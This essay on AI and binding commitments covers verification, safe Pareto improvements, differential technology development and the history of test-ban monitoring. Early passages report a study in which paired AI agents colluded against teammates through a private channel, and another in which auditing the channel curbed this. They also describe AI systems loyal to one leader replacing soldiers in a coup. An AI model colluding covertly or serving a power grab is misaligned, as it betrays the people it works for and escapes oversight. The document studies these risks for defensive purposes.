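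The evidence that agents collude without encouragement is weaker. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel but no instruction to favour themselves. The pair gained an advantage over its teammates with 11 of 19 models, but chance alone would produce an advantage in about half. When told to maximise its own reward, the pair gained an advantage with 15.

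Coup plotters also depend on trust. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of informing on the others, the chance that nobody informs is only 36%. A lie detector that helped the leader screen recruits and cut each person's chance of informing to 1% would raise that figure to 82%.

AI could also reduce the number of people a plot needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. If the plot above needed only three people, there would be an 86% chance that nobody informed, even without a lie detector. This scenario assumes AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as weapons development and already holds important roles in the government or the armed forces.

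### Should coordination tools be open?

Forethought still favours developing some coordination tools because the benefits could be very large, other people will probably build the tools anyway, and the rest of society could use them to organise against cartels and plotters. It thinks tools are least dangerous when their workings are transparent or many people can use them. For example, AI could analyse a proposed constitution or company charter and warn of ways to abuse it. A few people with sole access to this tool could exploit the weaknesses it found, but others could fix them if everyone had it.

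Wide access does not help everyone equally. Forethought notes that small groups with clear shared interests often find it easier to act together. Five companies can agree on a price more easily than five million customers can organise a boycott, even with the same software.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. If a tool exposes too much, governments and companies can use it for surveillance, but if it hides everything, criminals can use it to collude. Forethought does not claim to have solved this.

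One partial answer is to publish the agreement but keep the evidence secret. Two governments could announce that they limit AI training runs and name the body that checks compliance, while a sealed system protects their research. The United Nations Charter already requires members to register their treaties, although states still make secret agreements. A provider of confidential computing could refuse to run a contract until the parties had published its terms. Criminals would look for a provider without this rule, so the rule would work best while few companies offered the service.

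Regulators could also inspect private channels between companies' AI agents. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing a secret channel significantly reduced collusion. But inspections would make disclosure more burdensome for honest companies too.

### Agreements that nobody can correct

Nobody can correct a mistake in an agreement that cannot be broken. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow a particular decision theory permanently, and was later glad to have had no way to make it binding. A government could similarly bind itself to a treaty based on a poor forecast of AI progress. Forethought warns that after a coup, leaders might use AI systems to preserve their goals indefinitely.

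An expiry date limits the damage from a bad agreement, but it weakens a good one as the date approaches. Suppose the only penalty for cheating is the loss of a deal worth 2 a year. With five years left, L is 10, and a party complies under the small model's earlier numbers. With three years left, L is 6, so cheating adds only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 to the expected penalties, less than the gain of 2. The other side can foresee this and may cheat even earlier. To avoid this, the parties could extend the deal by a year every year unless one of them objects, so that five years always remain until then. If one did object, they would still need to agree on a successor, and the United States and Russia had none ready when New START expired.

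An exit clause lets a party leave openly instead of cheating. If a forbidden weapon takes a year to build and a party must give six months' notice under continued inspection, its rival has eighteen months to respond before the weapon is ready. But a party whose strength is growing can leave without penalty just when the treaty would begin to restrain it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, under a clause that requires three months' notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

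Renegotiation can correct mistakes without ending the deal, but it gives a stronger party a chance to demand better terms. It can also weaken penalties, because after a violation both sides may prefer a new agreement to a punishment that hurts each of them. A party that expects this has less reason to comply.

These harms are a reason to make commitments harder to escape quickly than to revise slowly. The parties to a treaty could automate its penalties but change its terms at scheduled reviews, with a long delay before any change took effect. This would still not bind a party that expected to be much stronger by the next review.

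### Making conflict less destructive

A party can try to avoid a commitment race by making its demand conditional. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, published in 2026 by a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that could each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Each could promise to back down if it found the other had made an incompatible commitment. But an AI that announced this would encourage the other to demand more, so both might prefer to make their demands unconditional.

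The group's main proposal is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain or fight that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The parties do not have to agree on who would have won, which matters in Chicken because a driver who expects to win 5 will reject a coin toss worth 3.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this could work. They give the second driver another option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving always pays more. But conceding produces a total of 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6. The drivers therefore agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and that what they write will determine what they do and what they pay each other.

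| What the drivers choose | Payoffs on the road | Payoffs on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery decides the outcome, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and both swerving otherwise. Each payoff on paper is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives stay the same. In the equilibrium described earlier, each still dares one time in six, and their average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

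A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. In the extortion example, the neighbour could build an AI negotiator that treats the deletion of a worthless file as seriously as a blackout. The extortionist could then threaten the file, which would take less effort than attacking the grid. If the negotiations failed, the neighbour would lose the file but keep its electricity. But the neighbour would be tempted to overrule the negotiator and ignore the threat, so the extortionist would need proof that the neighbour could not do so.

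In a third version, described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs keep their original demands but look for a less destructive outcome if those demands would lead to conflict. For example, two AIs that failed to agree might still compete for control but refrain from using a doomsday device. This limits the damage but doesn't settle who gets what.

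All these methods can fail before a conflict begins. A party that expects conflict to be less damaging may demand more, so CLR expects in its agenda that others will take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. The parties must also choose among many possible improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in randomly generated games that allowing payments made improvements more common but tended to make it harder to choose among them.

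Timing may matter too, as CLR's agenda suggests that surrogate goals may have to come before any other bargaining commitments. CLR expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for testing whether models make this mistake. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements have worked in theory and in simple games, but they depend on binding commitments that rival governments do not yet have.

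### A second sorting question

Capabilities that strengthen commitments should also be judged by whether they favour mutually agreed commitments over threats and secret pacts. A tool is more likely to favour mutual agreements if it requires the consent of everyone it affects and if outsiders can see that an agreement exists.

AI-assisted verification does fairly little harm. On-site inspections need the host's permission, and faster monitoring can prevent two parties from committing themselves at the same time. Companies can use monitoring to enforce a cartel, but competition authorities can also use it to detect one. Its net effect on competition depends on whether the authorities see at least as much as the companies do.

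Secure computation protects a cartel just as well as a treaty. Cartel members could use it to prove their sales figures to each other without leaving a record that investigators can read. Whether secure computation favours public agreements therefore depends mostly on external rules, such as a duty to publish a contract's terms.

Reliable lie detection would be more worrying. It could expose bluffs, but it would also make sincere threats more believable and help plotters and rulers find disloyal people. Some versions work without the speaker's consent. Narrow tests of AI systems, on questions both parties have agreed on, pose less of this danger.

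By default, AI delegates help threats more than agreements, because a threat needs only one party to bind itself while an agreement needs at least two. Designers could change this by building systems that become binding only after every party that might be penalised has signed. Such a system could enforce a treaty but not extortion, because the victim would have no reason to sign. It could still enforce a cartel, because the customers who pay the higher prices are not parties to the contract, so designers would also need to require that contracts be published.

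## Can the order in which these capabilities arrive be steered?

People already use AI forgeries in wars, while most tools for checking agreements about AI are still prototypes. If this gap lasts, agreements between rivals could fail before tools good enough to save them are ready. Differential technology development aims to close such gaps by speeding up protective technologies or slowing dangerous ones.

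The term "differential technological development" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom doubted anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed the approach to governments, charities and companies, using clean energy as their model. They claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same claim.

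Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives examples of the three types of technology that the approach favours. Safety technologies, such as code locks on nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk. Sandberg counts trustworthy verification methods as safety technologies. Some of these methods could also be substitutes, since a test that returns only "yes" or "no" might replace an inspection that exposes secrets.

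Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order in which AI changes the world "might be pretty malleable". A sudden breakthrough could produce extremely capable AI before much else has changed. Alternatively, AI could first improve how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, leaving them better prepared for more dangerous systems. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than in its guesses about what will come first.

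For commitments, the case for steering needs four premises:

1. The order in which capabilities arrive affects whether agreements survive.
2. Without intervention, the harmful capabilities will tend to arrive first.
3. Governments, funders or companies can change the relative timing by enough to matter.
4. Their efforts will not speed up the harmful capabilities as much as the helpful ones.

### When a temporary gap does lasting damage

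Suppose a detection rate p of at least 0.3 is needed to deter cheating on a deal, and p starts at 0.4. Better forgeries lower p by 0.2 and better sensors raise it by 0.2, so p ends at 0.4 whichever comes first. If the sensors come first, p rises to 0.6 and then falls back to 0.4, so the deal holds throughout. If the forgeries come first, p falls to 0.2, which is too low to deter cheating until the sensors arrive.

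This gap could do lasting harm, because one rival may use it to gain an advantage and then have less reason to accept the old terms. Rivals could probably restore a promise not to hack hospitals after a year of violations, but they might not be able to restore a limit on AI training runs, because a laboratory that has trained a forbidden model can keep copies of it. The first premise is therefore strongest where cheating can produce a lasting lead.

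The forum post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes the order in which two technologies arrive from when they arrive. Someone who cares only about order would not mind whether a dangerous technology came in 5 years or 50, if the protective one was equally likely to come first in both cases. For that person, delay helps only if people use the extra time to get the protective technology ready.

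### Which capabilities come first by default?

A harmful capability may need only one willing user. Suppose 20 groups could use a new forgery tool to undermine an agreement, and each has a 10% chance of doing so this year. The chance that at least one does is 88%. A verification system might need approval from two governments and from the AI industry in each country. If each approval has a 50% chance of coming this year, the chance of getting all four is about 6%.

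Sandberg points out that the same logic can favour protective research. If ten funders wrongly reject a useful project, an eleventh can still pay for it. However, a funder acting alone can get a verification tool built but cannot make two rival governments accept the tool's results.

A capability's arrival can be divided into invention, when someone shows that a method works, deployment, when someone puts it to real use, and adoption, when so many people rely on it that behaviour changes. A propagandist can go through all three in an afternoon with a public video generator. By contrast, in the 1960s the United States began to require code locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but the armed forces resented the locks and took many years to install them properly. According to Sandberg, they may have deliberately set the codes to zeros.

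Verification also attracts less commercial investment than some other coordination tools. Forethought expects companies to pay for AI that makes negotiation, arbitration and networking faster or cheaper. Confidential monitoring may need large investments up front, while many of its benefits would go to people who never pay for it. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses do. Rivals could therefore get tools for finding deals well before tools for checking whether those deals are kept.

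There are exceptions. Anthropic developed a prototype that proves which model gave an answer, and camera makers sell devices that sign their pictures. Some harmful capabilities also need institutions. An AI delegate can make a government's threat binding only if the government gives up control, which few leaders would do lightly. The second premise is well supported for synthetic evidence and persuasion, which work even when they are unreliable. It is weaker for lie detection. A ruler looking for disloyal staff needs much of the accuracy that a treaty inspector needs, although the ruler may care less about false accusations.

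### How much time could steering gain?

Developers cannot easily choose which capabilities a general-purpose AI model will have. They train it to predict a huge variety of text and then to do tasks such as programming and reasoning, and many abilities improve together. A model that reads code better can help a defender repair a flaw or an attacker exploit it. A model that better predicts how people will react to a sentence can help a mediator or a propagandist. Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good with bad.

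The relative timing of AI forgery and confidential AI auditing depends largely on what each needs besides the model. Forgery needs little else, while a confidential auditor also needs secure hardware, realistic tests, an agreed set of questions and two governments willing to use it. General AI progress won't provide all of these, but people can work on them without doing much to help forgers.

Suppose verification is due 36 months after the capability that undermines it. Funding that brings verification forward by 12 months cuts the gap to 24 months. If the same progress also brings the harmful capability forward by 12 months, the gap stays at 36 months and begins a year sooner. If it brings the harmful capability forward by only 3 months, the gap is 27 months.

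A shorter gap helps even if the order stays the same. If each month of the gap carries a 2% chance of a crisis that ends the agreement, the total chance of such a crisis is 52% over 36 months and 38% over 24 months.

The 12-month gain is plausible for some tools. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) estimates that some applications, especially those that companies already want to build, could be sped up by only weeks or months, while neglected ones could be sped up by many months or even years. Forethought finds it hard to imagine gaining decades. It adds that a small gain could reverse the order of two capabilities due at nearly the same time, but would not close a 36-month gap.

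Whether a project also speeds up harmful capabilities depends on what it builds. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that automated negotiation is peripheral to core AI progress, so working on it would do little to hasten more powerful AI. Automating one area of research is riskier because the methods may help automate others. But this reasoning concerns the pace of AI in general. An AI that negotiates better may also manipulate better, so a project can have little effect on that pace and still fail the fourth premise.

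Funding also has to address whatever is delaying verification. If engineers need 24 months to build a monitoring system and two governments need 36 to agree on who will run it, finishing the engineering in 12 months won't make verification start any sooner. A general slowdown in AI could help more in this case. If it delayed the harmful capability by 12 months while the diplomats kept working, the gap between that capability and verification would shrink from 36 months to 24. But rivals might need verification before they would agree to slow down.

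### Paying for better tools

Some ways of steering change what technology can do, while others change who can use it. Funding, procurement and standards mainly do the first.

A large recent example of public funding is Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), it will pay for tools that let AI agents deal securely with each other in untrusted environments while respecting their users' preferences. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* argues for starting now because AI agents are becoming more capable, they increasingly act in the physical world, and advanced cryptography and trusted hardware are becoming practical.

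ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes an "Arena", with a multi-million-pound prize pool, where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams can apply for funding to build open-source tools or do basic research. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months, with applications due by the end of October 2026. Short exploratory projects ran from December 2025 to February 2026, including one for ARIA on supply-chain data that outsiders can check cryptographically.

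The programme shows that a government will fund secure coordination between AI agents, but it has not yet shown that this funding has made any tool arrive sooner. Its Arena looks more like commerce than arms control, and companies may build some of the same tools anyway. But the competitions could produce a record, which treaty negotiators lack, of how such systems perform when other participants try to cheat. At £3 million per team, the whole budget would pay for only 16 teams, so the results may depend heavily on which projects ARIA chooses.

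Funders could choose projects using Sandberg's three conditions for a successful technical fix. The fix should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and it should improve an existing technology. Digitally signed sensor data meet all three conditions, because the signature directly prevents undetected changes to the data, anyone with the public key can check it, and the mathematics is decades old. Lie detection does badly on the second condition, since detectors that score well on familiar lies often fail on new ones.

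Other funders are still asking whether selective progress is possible. Clifton and Martin's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022) urged the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, to favour skills that reliably improve social welfare, because many cooperative skills also help with manipulation or coercion. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites research into how far the beneficial skills can be developed separately. It also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Training might make a delegate less inclined to deceive without removing its ability to do so, but a rival would then have to trust that the change in inclination will last.

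Funders can also pay for better tests. Forethought argues that good measures of performance speed up progress because developers can train systems against them. It adds that these measures may stay useful longer than software written for one model. For example, a public collection of staged treaty violations could help many teams improve AI auditors. Would-be violators could practise on the same collection, so its makers would have to keep some examples secret.

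Government orders can make a technology cheaper as well as create demand for it. Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number shipped. If secure enclosures for AI chips followed the same pattern, government orders that increased total shipments eightfold would roughly halve the price. But cost may matter less than trust, since neither bloc would want to rely on parts made by the other. Government orders might therefore help more by giving engineers from both sides years of experience with the same devices than by lowering the price.

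Standards matter most before companies install expensive equipment. If new data centres leave room for network taps and power meters, these can be added under a later treaty without rebuilding the sites. Sandberg quotes a common view among security engineers that security "should be built in", because safety features added late often do little. Adoption can still lag far behind a standard. Most cameras don't sign their pictures, for example, although the C2PA standard already provides a way to do it.

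### Changing who can use a model

A company can also give defenders early access to a new model without changing the model. Suppose software maintainers get it three months before the public does and need two months to find and repair a flaw. Users who install the repair immediately are safe when attackers get the model. A hospital that takes six months to install the repair is still exposed for five months after the public release. Since attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was, early access may leave slow organisations worse off unless someone helps them install repairs.

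Early access could also help the makers of forgery detectors. Detectors often fail on videos from generators they were not trained on. If companies shared sample fakes with detector makers before each release, the detectors might be ready when forgers began using the new generator. This would not help with a generator that a state built in secret.

Choosing who gets access first is also a political decision. A government agency that defends networks may work closely with one that attacks them, so a rival could see early access as preparation for an attack. A reader of a forum post by Lizka, who co-wrote Forethought's 2025 article, worried that an authoritarian government with first access to superior strategic advice could use it to entrench its power, perhaps without the public learning that the technology existed. Giving several countries or an international body access at the same time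 would reduce this risk but make leaks more likely.

Companies can restrict a model to approved users or withhold its weights. This works best against people who lack the resources to build their own model. It may have little effect on a major power that can train one.

Even so, restrictions on other attackers could help two major powers keep a deal. In the earlier cyber example, an honest state stayed out because others carried out ten attacks, which raised the false alarm rate f to about 0.4. If restrictions prevented six of the ten, f would fall to about 0.19, and the honest state would join. With p at 0.4, it would also comply, because (0.4 − 0.19) × 10 is 2.1, just above the 2 it could gain by cheating.

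Governments can also restrict access to the equipment needed to build a model. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed the company to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to match ASML's machines. Such restrictions can gain years, but they slow all AI work in a country that cannot buy the chips, including work on verification as well as work on cyber attacks.

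### The attempt to hold back encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading because officials worried about crime and national security. Companies needed a licence to export it, and many sold weakened versions abroad. Sandberg writes that the controls largely failed because algorithms and code are easy to copy and global trade over the internet was growing.

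The program PGP is one example. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released it for free in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The US government loosened most of its controls in 2000.

American officials had also promoted a substitute, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities recover the keys. It found few buyers. People who wanted privacy from the government had little reason to trust a device that gave the government access. If one rival designed a verification device, the other would have similar reason to distrust it.

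Sandberg concludes from a range of historical cases that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority controls the decision. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions, and encryption met all three: people could develop it cheaply and out of sight, many wanted it, and many parties were involved. A trained AI model resembles the encryption program PGP once its weights are public, but training the largest models still requires big data centres and scarce chips. Controls therefore have a better chance before training than after release, although cheaper training methods will gradually weaken them.

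The controls had some effect, since many foreign customers used weak encryption for years. But they delayed a technology that now helps people keep agreements. Signed sensor readings, cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on openly available cryptography. Officials had focused on criminal uses of encryption, and if they had succeeded in restricting it, they would have held back these protective uses too.

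### Preparing for a test ban before the politics allowed it

Scientists had more success with methods for detecting nuclear tests. Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that an international disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22, 1976, after working papers from Sweden and other countries. The group was to design ways for countries to detect and identify seismic events together, so that they could check compliance with a future ban on all nuclear tests. Its 1984 report to the Conference on Disarmament included a draft operating manual for international data centres, twelve years before there was a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

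The group then tested its ideas in an exercise described in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*. Thirty-seven countries sent seismic data through a network built for weather reports. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed the data and sent back lists of where the events had occurred. The United States and the Soviet Union thus worked together on parts of a monitoring system during the Cold War.

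In 1993 the group decided to hold a third, much larger test. One aim, according to *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996), was to give timely technical information to diplomats, who began negotiating a treaty in January 1994. The test began full-scale operation a year later, and countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. According to North and Stead, the test continued until February 2000 and collected data from more than 200 facilities. The treaty organisation's own data centre then took over.

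This is good evidence that joint trials can make a verification system ready sooner. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies and gave the group much of the credit. The other three detect radioactive material, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. Comparing seismology with them is imperfect because it also had a long history of military funding and scientific use. Still, the diplomats of 1994 did not have to invent a monitoring network first.

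The trials did not create the political will for a ban, but *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea alive when there was little interest in one. Some of the technical ability was much older. In the late 1960s, Norway and the United States agreed to build a large array of seismometers in Norway. After the Cold War, researchers compared its recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that it had detected every test, according to PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute.

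A working verification system had been invented and deployed, but adoption remained incomplete. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, identify concerns about verification as a key reason. The treaty has still not entered into force.

Joint trials of AI monitoring would also expose more secrets than seismic trials. A seismometer reveals little about a country's industry, so the group could exchange data at a low disclosure cost D. Tests of AI monitoring might reveal how a laboratory trains its models. Rivals could first test the tools on open models and purpose-built computers, but this would not show whether the tools work on real projects.

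Daley suggests rules that would make such trials harder to dismiss. The parties would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who paid, have others repeat the work and publish the uncertainty in the results. A trusted panel could keep sensitive methods secret so that the trials did not teach people how to cheat. These rules would have addressed some of the arguments over the test ban, where opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

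Governments are considering the same model for nuclear disarmament. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) describes a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a standing group within the United Nations. The proposal followed nearly two decades of work on the technical problems.

### The case against steering

Sceptics argue that competition will undo most attempts to steer. If one company delays a profitable capability, another can supply it, and Forethought accepts that this makes slowing capabilities down difficult. Funding for protective projects can also displace work that companies would have done anyway. If a grant brings a monitoring tool forward by 12 months, but a company responds by cancelling a project that would have brought it forward by nine, the grant has gained only three months.

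This objection is strongest for tools with a ready market. It is weaker for confidential monitoring between governments, which has few private investors for public money to displace. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology despite their commercial potential.

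A second objection is that people often cannot tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen's example is Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which would have protected Americans from attack but might also have made an American first strike more likely by reducing the threat of retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Much of verification is surveillance, so the effects of verification depend on who controls it and what they can see.

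Forecasts have also gone badly wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, reportedly said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth bombers. Bostrom himself suggested in 2002 that superintelligence was worth having early, partly because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective.

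Poor forecasts greatly reduce the value of steering. If a funder can shift the relative timing by 12 months but backs the wrong technology 40% of the time, it gains only 2.4 months on average (0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 12). Funders can improve these odds by choosing narrow projects with direct effects and reviewing them often. The effects of a tamper-evident camera, for example, are easier to predict than those of a better AI negotiator.

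The final objection is that there may be too little time. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years, while a new AI model can make a specialised tool obsolete within months. Future AI may also repeat today's engineering cheaply, in which case funders might do better to wait. If AI advances quickly from modest to extremely powerful systems, as in Forethought's scenario of a sudden breakthrough, few of the protective tools will be in use when they matter most.

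Forethought replies that large jumps in technology are rare, so weaker systems will probably change a great deal before stronger ones arrive. It also suggests investing in work that will be hard to automate, such as projects that depend on people or physical experiments. Much of verification is hard to automate for the same reasons. AI may soon write the software for an inspection system, but officials will still have to negotiate access, install equipment and learn whether they can trust the results. Waiting for better AI would delay this slower work.

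Short timelines change which tools to pursue. If the dangerous capabilities are a year or two away, rivals may have to accept intrusive inspections, which can begin soon, and replace them later with more discreet methods. With the numbers used earlier in the small model, an honest party would accept such inspections as long as D was at most 3.
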